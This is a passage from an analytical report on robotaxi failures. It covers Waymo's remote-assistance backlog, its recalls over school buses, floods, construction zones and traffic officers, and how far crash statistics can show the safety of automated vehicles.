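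All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars request remote help, Senator Markey's office (2026) reports. Motional did say that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent in 2026, a drop it attributes to better lane changes and avoidance. But because these figures are shares of all remote interactions, they do not show how often such obstacles led to one. A car would also make fewer requests if it failed to recognise an obstacle as unusual.

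### The cost of stopping

A car that stops in a fast lane becomes an obstacle, so it is safer to stop on the shoulder, where it is usually out of the way. Waymo has a tool that lets staff prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

A stopped autonomous car can also delay other people. During a mass shooting in Austin in 2026, a Waymo that could not handle the situation blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer got into the Waymo and drove it away.

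A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 left Waymo cars stopped in streets across the city. The outage affected as many as 130,000 customers at one point, and videos showed the cars with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Waymo's cars were already designed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that they sometimes also sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service and directed the cars to pull over so that it could return them to its depots in groups.

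Remote assistance works because cars rarely need help at the same time. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Waymo did not publish the number of requests or the waiting times, but a hypothetical example shows how quickly a queue can grow. If 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 40 requests a minute. If 60 requests arrive each minute, 200 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and the next car to ask waits five minutes.

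Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure", not a software fault in the cars. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, points out that some stopped robotaxis blocked others, so staff might have had to move them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately.

Hoodline (2025) reported that city officials sharply criticised the stalled cars. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance. Markey (2026) urged the US road-safety regulator to act, calling the industry "deeply opaque about its reliance on human operators".

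Waymo's main fix was a software update that alerts its cars to regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests for remote help and shorten queues, but it also gives people fewer chances to correct a car that has misread a junction. The update deals only with power cuts, while floods, large crowds or citywide road closures could also disrupt many cars at once. Waymo also promised to revise its emergency procedures and expand its training for first responders. Its cars disrupted traffic again during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, although CBS News does not report the cause.

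## Recalls and incidents involving barriers, closed roads and traffic officers

Some failures come to light only on public roads. In one of the best-documented cases, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver behind the wheel was looking at her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. At about 43 miles an hour, the car was then more than 100 metres away, and it needed about 45 metres to stop on a dry road. The software alternately labelled her "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a newly detected object.

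A person walking at 1.4 metres per second crosses a 3.5-metre lane in 2.5 seconds, and software that has tracked them for even one second can predict the crossing. When tracking restarts, the software has no earlier movement to work from, so at several moments Uber's software treated Herzberg as stationary. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited another second before braking. Uber had added that delay to prevent hard braking for false alarms.

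The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety management. The software detected an object but misinterpreted it and responded too late.

### What a recall filing contains

Few later incidents have such a detailed public explanation. For most, the main evidence is a recall filing, which a manufacturer must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, when it finds a safety defect. NHTSA publishes these filings as Part 573 reports, but the manufacturer writes them.

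A Waymo recall usually means a software update or a limit on where the cars may drive. Waymo owns all its cars, so no customer has to take one to a workshop, and the company has often completed the update before filing. Each recall tends to cover the whole driverless fleet because cars with the same software have the same defect. The number of recalled vehicles therefore does not indicate how serious the defect is, and its rise from 1,212 in May 2025 to 4,488 in November 2026 is largely due to the fleet's growth.

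The recall form has a field for the cause of the defect. Waymo left it blank or entered "not reported" in its filings on barriers, school buses, flooding and construction zones. Any explanation therefore has to come from a short description of the defect and a chronology, which together usually take up about a page.

### Chains and gates

Waymo's cars had at least 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused injuries. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the agency opened an investigation in May 2024 and cited seven of these collisions. Waymo then reported nine more.

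Waymo attributes the collisions to how its software detected the barriers or responded to them. That wording covers missed objects, misinterpretations and wrong responses, which need different repairs, but Waymo does not say how many collisions were of each type. For example, a chain that the software misses because it lies between two lidar scan lines requires better detection, while a gate that the software detects but expects to open requires a change in prediction or planning.

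Waymo's remedy was a software update released on 7 November 2024, which reached the whole fleet by 26 December. Waymo claims that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but gives no collision rate before or after it. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, during the rollout, and the filing does not show whether that car already had the new software. There appears to be no later recall over chains or gates, but this is weak evidence that the update worked, because a collision does not automatically lead to a recall.

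Before its problems with barriers, Waymo recalled cars over how they detected and responded to poles, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026).

### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, and wait until the driver switches off the lights and retracts the arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's clearest account of how any of its defects arose:

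1. The car stopped or began to stop for the school bus.
2. The software determined that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. A feature designed to keep the car out of the way of priority vehicles made it drive on, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its arm extended.

The feature existed before the release of 20 August 2025 but caused trouble only after that release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The new predictions caused the software to treat its own vehicle as blocking another when it should have stayed where it was.

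The rules to stay behind a stopped school bus and to keep out of a bus's way are both sensible, but they conflicted here and the software ranked them wrongly. The ranking did no visible harm until a change to the prediction software made both rules apply at once, so testing the prediction software by itself could have shown an improvement. Log replay could have revealed the problem if the test had included recordings of cars waiting beside school buses. Such a recording stays valid as long as the new software also waits, and the replay would immediately show any attempt to drive off.

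The first known case was on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour and then passed the bus. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed an update that prioritized staying stopped over moving out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the defect, the last on 14 November, but no collisions.

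The filing covers only cars that stopped, or started to stop, and then drove on. A car that never recognised it had to stop would break the same law for a different reason, and changing the ranking would not fix that. NHTSA had opened its own investigation after a media report about a car that approached a bus from a side street on the bus's right and passed in front of it. In its letter, NHTSA said the car failed "to stop and remain stopped", but that wording does not show whether the car had the same defect.

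BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 violations by Waymo cars in November 2025. In one, a car passed a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district counted at least five violations after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. Some of those cars may not yet have had the update, which took 12 days to reach the whole fleet.

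That explanation cannot cover later cases. The NTSB is investigating a violation from January 2026, two months after the rollout ended. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering nearly 3,000 cars to investigate whether the recall's remedy was adequate. Most of the violations in question happened after Waymo reported the remedy complete, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The update may not have corrected the ranking in some situations, or the cars may also pass buses for reasons the filing did not cover.

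### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". Driving on was the wrong response because the car had detected the possible danger.

Slowing down for a closer look helps less with a flood than with an object the car can't identify. Cameras and lidar detect the surface of muddy water but not its depth, so the car may not be able to tell how deep the water is before driving into it. Waymo says the defect is limited to faster roads, where a car that stops in its lane could be hit from behind. Waymo does not say whether its planner accounted for that danger, but this would explain why a car slowed without stopping.

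On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from where and when fast roads were more likely to flood. It did not change how the cars respond to water. NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and required an amended report.

The restrictions did not keep every car out of floodwater. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reports. Such restrictions depend on predicting where water will collect, but heavy rain can flood a street that has no history of flooding.

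### Construction zones in spring 2026

Waymo began offering freeway rides in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and entered freeway construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help the cars identify closures. Road authorities had planned these closures, so a reliable list of them could have kept the cars away without better perception.

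On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove out of the open lane, between cones, and into lanes with active construction. The April measures had not prevented further entries, although the circumstances were different. Waymo says the software may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first cause would be a rule conflict and the second a misinterpretation.

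The two causes can reinforce each other. In an invented example, a planner gives each path a penalty and chooses the path with the lowest. Staying beside a lorry that is drifting out of its lane has a penalty of 8, and entering a closed lane has a penalty of 5, so the car enters the closed lane. Engineers then raise the penalty for entering a closed lane to 50. If the perception system puts the chance that the lane is closed at 100 per cent, the car now stays out. But if it puts the chance at only 10 per cent, the expected penalty is 50 × 0.1 = 5, which is still below 8, so the car enters. At 20 per cent, the expected penalty is 10 and the car stays out.

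Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days. All the cars had the same software, so one confusing closure can mislead every car that reaches it, whereas human drivers tend to make different mistakes. The 13 entries are therefore weaker evidence about how often the cars fail than 13 unrelated ones would be. The clustering also suggests a simple safeguard, which is to warn the rest of the fleet as soon as one car enters a closure, but a person or monitoring system would have to notice that first entry.

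Waymo filed two versions of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) about this defect. In the first, dated 17 June, it promised software improvements and additional "operational protocols" without describing them. In the amended version, dated 2 July, Waymo reports that the software update improves recognition of construction zones, prioritises them over other freeway hazards and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. The update also improves the response to emergency vehicles in these zones, and Waymo gave its remote assistants more scope to help a car that has entered one.

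Slowing down is a useful backup. With the same response time and braking, a car that needs 85 metres to stop from 65 miles an hour needs only about 22 metres from 30. Slowing down also gives remote staff more time to answer. An answer might take five seconds, in which a car at 65 miles an hour covers about 145 metres. But the car slows only if it detects that it may be in a construction zone.

Reports differ on when freeway service resumed. In the amended filing, Waymo says it "began to resume freeway operations" on 25 June. Talk 650 KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) announced the return on 30 July, after a two-month pause, in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*, from the French technology site Clubic, also dates a gradual return to late July. The filing is the better source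 for the June date because Waymo gave it to its regulator only a week later. The late-July date probably marks the return of freeway rides for the public. The pause began on 19 May, so two months fits late July better than 25 June, and "operations" can include driving without paying passengers.

### Closed lanes again in autumn 2026

The June software did not solve the problem. Waymo's next recall, 26E086, concerns 11 more entries into closed freeway lanes. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reports that eight happened between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries.

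The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong gives more of the chronology in *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. In the first eight cases, Waymo's cars did not correctly recognise lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. On 6 November, Waymo limited where its cars could drive to keep them away from closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into a construction zone marked with cones, and Waymo added more limits on 10 and 11 November.

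California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), quoted by Kelety (2026) in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, describes two other events. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and on 6 November another tried to pass police cars on a freeway in San Francisco. If these dates are right, these four cars were among the first eight, and the three of 9 November were a separate group.

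The police cars were conducting a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that officers weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to slow the traffic behind them and open a gap ahead, so that crews can clear debris or a crash. The Waymo tried to overtake the police cars and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

A traffic break closes a road without cones, signs or other stationary objects. The car evidently avoided hitting the police cars, so it had probably detected them, but it seems to have misinterpreted them as slow vehicles to overtake. The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles but, according to Waymo, only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. An ordinary stretch of freeway with police cars on it may not have met that condition.

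On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. According to CBS News, the DMV said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over those in May. The ban stays in place until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations.

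Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in all its markets on the same day, including Phoenix, Miami, Austin, the Bay Area and Los Angeles. A spokesperson told Kelety that freeway testing would continue with trained specialists behind the wheel. Waymo's cars still drive on city streets, where the company says it provides over half a million trips a week.

Waymo filed the recall on 19 November. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, the company described this recall and another filed the same day as voluntary and as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy for closed lanes. The interim remedy is to keep its robotaxis off freeways.

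The 11 entries show that the June update did not prevent all such failures. It is unclear whether the update made them less likely, because Waymo has not published how many closures its cars passed correctly in either period. The fleet had grown since the spring and freeway service had expanded to Miami and Austin, so a lower failure rate could still have produced a similar number of entries.

### An officer out of view

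The other recall of 19 November, 26E087, began with a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car moved off without a signal to go and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

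Tiền Phong adds Waymo's explanation that the software did not reliably retain a traffic director's signal while the person was temporarily out of view. The software seems to have discarded the order when it lost sight of the person who gave it, much as the software in Tempe discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions when her label changed. The car had read the signal correctly, but the order no longer applied in its later model of the scene, so the failure is best classed as a misinterpretation.

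Temporal logic expresses the rule that the car broke in one line:

always (stop signal → (stationary until released))

The word "until" keeps the order in force even when the officer is out of view. Software that checks only whether a stop signal is currently visible breaks this rule, because it lets the car leave as soon as a passing bus blocks the view. However, a car that follows the rule strictly would wait forever if the officer finished work and walked away while out of view, so it needs another way to end the wait, such as a request for remote assistance.

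An engineer could have found this failure in simulation. The scene needs an officer, a stop signal and a passing vehicle tall enough to hide the officer, and a search could vary how long the view stays blocked. The specification is equally simple, but the hard part is thinking to include the obstruction, as with the orange car behind the orange cones.

Waymo began installing an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November. It knows of no other collision caused by this defect. Too little time has passed to judge whether the update fixed the defect, and a car that started moving too early without hitting anything might not appear in any public record.

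A car that retains signals must also decide which ones to obey. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if someone who is not a police officer waves it through a red light, or if an officer directs it onto a highway where it may not drive. The second situation has become more likely since November, because every freeway in California is now off limits to Waymo's driverless cars.

### What kinds of failure caused the recalls

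Sorting the cases by type involves some guesswork, because most of the filings leave more than one explanation open.

| Case | Did the software detect the hazard or signal? | Likely failure type | Did the first remedy hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Yes, under changing labels | Misinterpretation and wrong response | Not comparable |
| Chains and gates | Unclear | Missed object, misinterpretation or wrong response | No later recall known |
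| School buses | Yes | Rule conflict | Violations continued |
| Flooded road | Yes | Wrong response | No, more cars entered flooded streets |
| Phoenix ramps | It did not recognise the closure signs | Missed object or misinterpretation | No, seven Bay Area entries followed |
| Bay Area lanes | Unclear | Rule conflict, misinterpretation or both | No, 11 entries followed in autumn |
| Autumn closed lanes | Probably the police cars, otherwise unclear | Mostly misinterpretation | No, three entries followed within days |
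| Officer out of view | Yes, then lost from view | Misinterpretation | Too early to judge |

In half of these cases, the software had clearly detected what mattered, and none of the others definitely involved a missed object. Perfect detection of unfamiliar objects would not have prevented the school-bus violations, the drive into the flood or the crash at the hand-directed junction. Testing for those failures requires running the whole system, with the planner connected, in scenes long enough for a bus to start flashing its lights or an officer to disappear.

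Missed objects may be more common than the recalls suggest. Waymo and NHTSA learn about events that trigger a collision report, a citation, a complaint or a video. A car that runs over a flattened wet-floor sign without damage may trigger none of these and leave no record in its own data, whereas a mistake at a closure full of workers and police has many witnesses. The recalls are therefore good evidence that misinterpretations and rule conflicts occur, but not of how common each type of failure is.

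### Why the fixes did not last

The dates show how long Waymo took to respond to each defect and to file a recall.

| Defect | First reported event | Main update or first restriction | Recall filed | First event to filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains and gates | 4 December 2022 | 7 November 2024 | 12 May 2025 | 29 months |
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | 5 November 2025 | 10 December 2025 | 79 days |
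| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 16 days |
| Construction zones | 11 April 2026 | After the review began on 20 April 2026 | 17 June 2026 | 67 days |
| Closed lanes | October 2026 | 6 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | Up to 49 days |
| Hand-directed traffic | 8 May 2026 | Mid-September 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 195 days |

Philip Koopman, who regards the quick fixes as a pattern, wrote in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* after the construction-zone recall that the failures cast doubt on how the company validates such changes. He also asked why Waymo had not filed recalls from the start, since it later acknowledged the same problems as safety defects, and whether it had made other quick fixes that the public had not heard about. His case grew stronger in November, when three more cars entered a closure three days after Waymo had restricted them.

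Acting quickly is still better than leaving the cars unchanged while engineers look for a permanent repair. Waymo reduced the risk by restricting its cars on the day of the San Antonio flood, even though some later entered water elsewhere. The hand-signal defect shows the risk of taking longer, because the first cars received an update about four months after the crash and Waymo has not described any restriction before then. Koopman's objection applies more strongly to Waymo's return to freeways in June, because the company had time to test the repair first.

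The rarer the failure was, the more testing Waymo would have needed to show that the update reduced it. Suppose the old software entered one in every 1,000 closures it passed. To be 95 per cent confident that the new software does better, testers would need it to pass about 3,000 independent closures without entering any. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and began to return to freeways nine days later. It may have gathered evidence from test drivers and simulations before then, but it has published none. Simulated closures would have to include details such as an unusually wide gap between cones.

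Koopman also suspects that Waymo's move to end-to-end learning is a deeper cause. According to Clubic, he told The Verge that Waymo has since had trouble with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones. A system that learns from examples can go wrong when something familiar appears in an unusual setting.

The public evidence neither confirms nor refutes Koopman's explanation. A learned system could easily treat a wide gap as an opening, but so could a modular system with a badly chosen threshold. The school-bus defect is evidence against the explanation, because Waymo describes it as a conflict between a deliberately designed feature and new prediction software, which can happen when engineers change one part of a modular system. To test the explanation, an outsider would need to know how often the cars entered closures before and after the design changed. Waymo offered no public freeway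 rides before November 2025, so there may be no useful earlier record.

### Other developers and missing records

Most of this evidence concerns Waymo, partly because it operates the largest driverless fleet in the United States and partly because it files detailed chronologies. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 332 vehicles in December 2025 because they could cross the centre line near junctions. This was also a failure to follow traffic rules, but it involved no road closure or traffic officer.

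Tesla's record is harder to compare. BGR mentions 58 incident reports behind an NHTSA investigation into the company's self-driving technology. The cars under investigation require a human driver to supervise, so drivers may have prevented other failures from becoming incidents. In 2025, Tesla had the written descriptions of its robotaxi crashes withheld from NHTSA's public data as confidential business information, so readers could see that a crash had occurred but not whether it involved a cone, a chain or a closed lane.

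In August 2025, a robotaxi operated by the Chinese company Baidu reportedly fell into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger on board. No technical explanation appears to have been published. If barriers surrounded the pit, the car either failed to detect them or drove through a gap, much as the Waymos drove between cones. If there were no barriers, the car had to detect missing road rather than an object. A geometric detector that looks for surfaces rising above the road, like the one in Perception Simplex, is not designed to do that.

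These differences in disclosure make recalls an unreliable way to rank developers. A company that monitors its fleet closely, reports every entry into a closed lane and files a recall for each defect will have a longer public record than one that does none of this, even if their cars drive equally well. The filings also omit how many closures, school buses and traffic officers the cars handled correctly. Eleven entries in under six weeks would be a failure rate of one in 100 if the fleet had passed 1,100 closed lanes, but one in 10,000 if it had passed 110,000.

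## What crash statistics can show about rare situations

Crash statistics include the miles driven without a failure, which recall filings leave out, so they can show whether robotaxis injure people more or less often per mile than human drivers do. Most of the US evidence again concerns Waymo, because other companies publish little or nothing about their mileage.

### Where the 82 per cent figure comes from

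In autumn 2026, Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) and Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) reported that Waymo had 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. Potter attributed the figure to the company. It comes from Waymo's public safety data, which compare the crash reports Waymo must submit to NHTSA with police records of human crashes. The latest edition covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta, up to the end of June 2026. It counts crashes regardless of fault and includes injuries to people outside the Waymo.

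| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals are calculated from the crash counts implied by Waymo's figures, about 183, 80 and 3. They reflect chance variation in those counts but not errors in the human benchmark, which is treated as exact.

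The injury figure has hardly changed. Waymo also reported a reduction of 82 per cent at 170 million miles and at 220 million. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) says that a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers found a reduction of 80 per cent over the first 7.1 million miles. A later paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of them.

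Waymo builds the human benchmark from police and mileage records for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then raises the injury rate to account for crashes not reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32 per cent of the total. If 68 reported crashes represent 100 actual ones, the benchmark without this correction would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74 per cent. The airbag comparison has no such correction and still shows an 82 per cent reduction, so the result does not depend on the correction.

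In October 2024, Waymo began adjusting its human benchmark for location (Waymo, 2025). Suppose human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles in a city's quiet districts and 6 in its busy ones, and drive three-quarters of their miles in the quiet districts. The city average is 3. A robotaxi fleet that drives three-quarters of its miles in the busy districts should be compared with a benchmark of 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 6 = 5. If the fleet has 3 injury crashes per million miles, its rate equals the city average but is 40 per cent below the adjusted benchmark. Waymo cannot adjust for time of day in the same way, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

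### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, supported a separate analysis by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) in the preprint *Rise of the machines*. The three researchers read written descriptions of automated-vehicle crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, rather than estimating how many human crashes go unreported. Because such judgements are subjective, at least two of the three had to agree.

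Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met or might have met this test in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers on similar roads. The rate was 68 per cent lower for all such crashes (95 per cent interval 60 to 75) and 81 per cent lower for those with injuries (68 to 89).

The two analyses agree closely on injuries overall but use very different human crash rates. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues measured 1.27 in *Rise of the machines*. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference is probably geographic, because Waymo gives more weight to the streets its cars use most, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. As a result, Waymo claims a 90 per cent reduction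 in San Francisco, while the rates from Teoh and colleagues imply 76 per cent. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any exact percentage.

Critics cited by Infobae object that the average human driver may be distracted or driving an old car without automatic braking. Swiss Re, an insurer, and Waymo tested part of this objection by comparing insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90 per cent fewer than the newest ones. Newer safety equipment therefore explains little of the difference. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be harder, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

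Crash statistics are less informative about unfamiliar objects. Teoh and colleagues excluded 76 of 977 incidents that they did not consider crashes, such as running over small road debris. They would probably also have excluded a robotaxi flattening a wet-floor sign. Waymo's data include only 2 single-vehicle crashes with injuries, compared with 72 predicted by the human benchmark. This is good evidence that its cars seldom hurt anyone by hitting an obstacle on a city street, but it doesn't show how often they hit one.

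### What miles without a fatal crash can prove

Deaths are so rare that even a long record without one proves little. Suppose a fleet has λ fatal crashes per mile on average. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−λn) when λ is small. The upper 95 per cent bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / n = 2.996 / n ≈ 3 / n

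In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, used this reasoning to estimate how far automated cars would have to drive to match human drivers. At the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the answer is

n = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

The required mileage changes little from year to year. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.13 for 2018, which would require 265 million miles.

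Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, slightly less than the 275 million required. Its total had grown by about 50 million miles in three months, so it almost certainly passed 275 million in July. But that requirement assumes no deaths. With one fatal crash, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 and the required distance rises to 435 million miles. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury figure without listing them separately, and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

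Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles through the end of 2024. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would average 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of having none.

### Why closed-lane entries barely affect crash rates

The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that the DMV imposed the ban after Waymo's cars repeatedly entered construction zones. The article also cites the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. The crash rate can fall even while the cars repeatedly enter construction zones.

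Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, where the reported entries took place. The 11 entries of autumn 2026 also caused no collisions, so they would not appear in a freeway crash rate either. Even if all 13 entries of the previous spring had injured someone and Waymo had counted them, its total would have risen from about 183 injury crashes to 196, and the headline reduction would have fallen only from 82 to 81 per cent.

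A more useful measure would be the share of closures that the cars enter. The number of closures they encounter has not been published, so the table uses two assumed numbers for the period of the 11 autumn entries.

| Closures encountered (assumed) | Share entered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 in 182 | 1 in 364 to 1 in 102 |
| 200,000 | 1 in 18,182 | 1 in 36,400 to 1 in 10,200 |

The estimates vary by a factor of 100 because the number of encounters is unknown, while chance accounts for a factor of less than four between the ends of the interval in each row. The intervals also assume that the entries were independent, although three of the cars entered the same closure on US Route 101.

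Waymo would need to match its routes with road authorities' records to count how many closures its cars encountered, because the cars' own data omit the closures they missed. Comparing the cars with people would also require the share of closures that human drivers enter by mistake, and there appears to be no published figure for that.

### Changing software and shared faults

Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine all its software releases, because dividing the miles by release would leave too few crashes in each group. Recent releases strongly affect the overall result, since about 100 million of the miles, or 37 per cent, date from the first half of 2026. But a new fault can still go unnoticed in the total. The school-bus defect of August 2025 would have gone unnoticed even if it had caused a few injuries.

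A bad update would also take time to show up in crash counts. Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week by its 170-million-mile edition. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that means about 2.7 injury crashes a week. If an update doubled the rate, the average would rise to 5.4, but even at the original rate, about one week in seven would have five or more by chance. A full test of a new release's effect on deaths would take 275 million miles, or more than a year at that pace, and Waymo would probably have replaced the software by then.

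Shared software can also make many cars fail together, as the clustered construction-zone entries of spring 2026 suggest. In an invented example, 1,000 cars pass a road closure every night, and the average chance of entering it is one in 1,000. If the cars have independent human drivers, about one car enters on a typical night, and five or more enter on about one night in 270. If the cars instead run identical software that misreads only one closure layout, and that layout appears on one night in 1,000, all 1,000 cars enter on that night, although the average chance is still one in 1,000.

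This also weakens the 3/n rule. If all the cars respond alike, 500 nights without an entry amount to only 500 independent tests, even though the fleet has passed closures 500,000 times. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3/500, or 0.6 per cent, rather than 6 in a million. The fleet with the hidden fault would have a 61 per cent chance of completing 500 nights with a clean record.

Real fleets fall between these extremes. Cars reach a closure at different angles and in different traffic, and a badly marked closure can mislead many human drivers too. Shared software also has an advantage, because one good fix improves every car, while each human driver has to learn separately.

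### Weighing overall harm against rare failures

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the US association of state highway safety offices, argues for judging robotaxis by data from millions of miles instead of by a viral video or an isolated incident. Smart Cities Dive quotes him in its coverage of *Rise of the machines*. His argument is the stronger one when the decision is whether robotaxis should operate at all. Waymo's figures imply 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had. Withdrawing the cars because of rare mistakes could leave more people hurt if human drivers took over those trips.

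Koopman, by contrast, argues that aggregate safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases, Infobae reports. His objection is strongest when a failure has had few chances to cause harm. Eleven entries into closures without a collision are compatible with a collision risk of up to 24 per cent per entry, at 95 per cent confidence, and that upper limit would be higher if the entries were not independent. A construction crew would have little protection from a car at freeway speed. If the fleet grows tenfold and its software does not improve, it will enter about ten times as many closures.

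The low injury rate on city streets therefore supports keeping the cars there. It is not evidence against California's freeway ban, because it doesn't cover freeway driving or the kind of failure that prompted the ban.

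## Safety cases, standards and permission to operate

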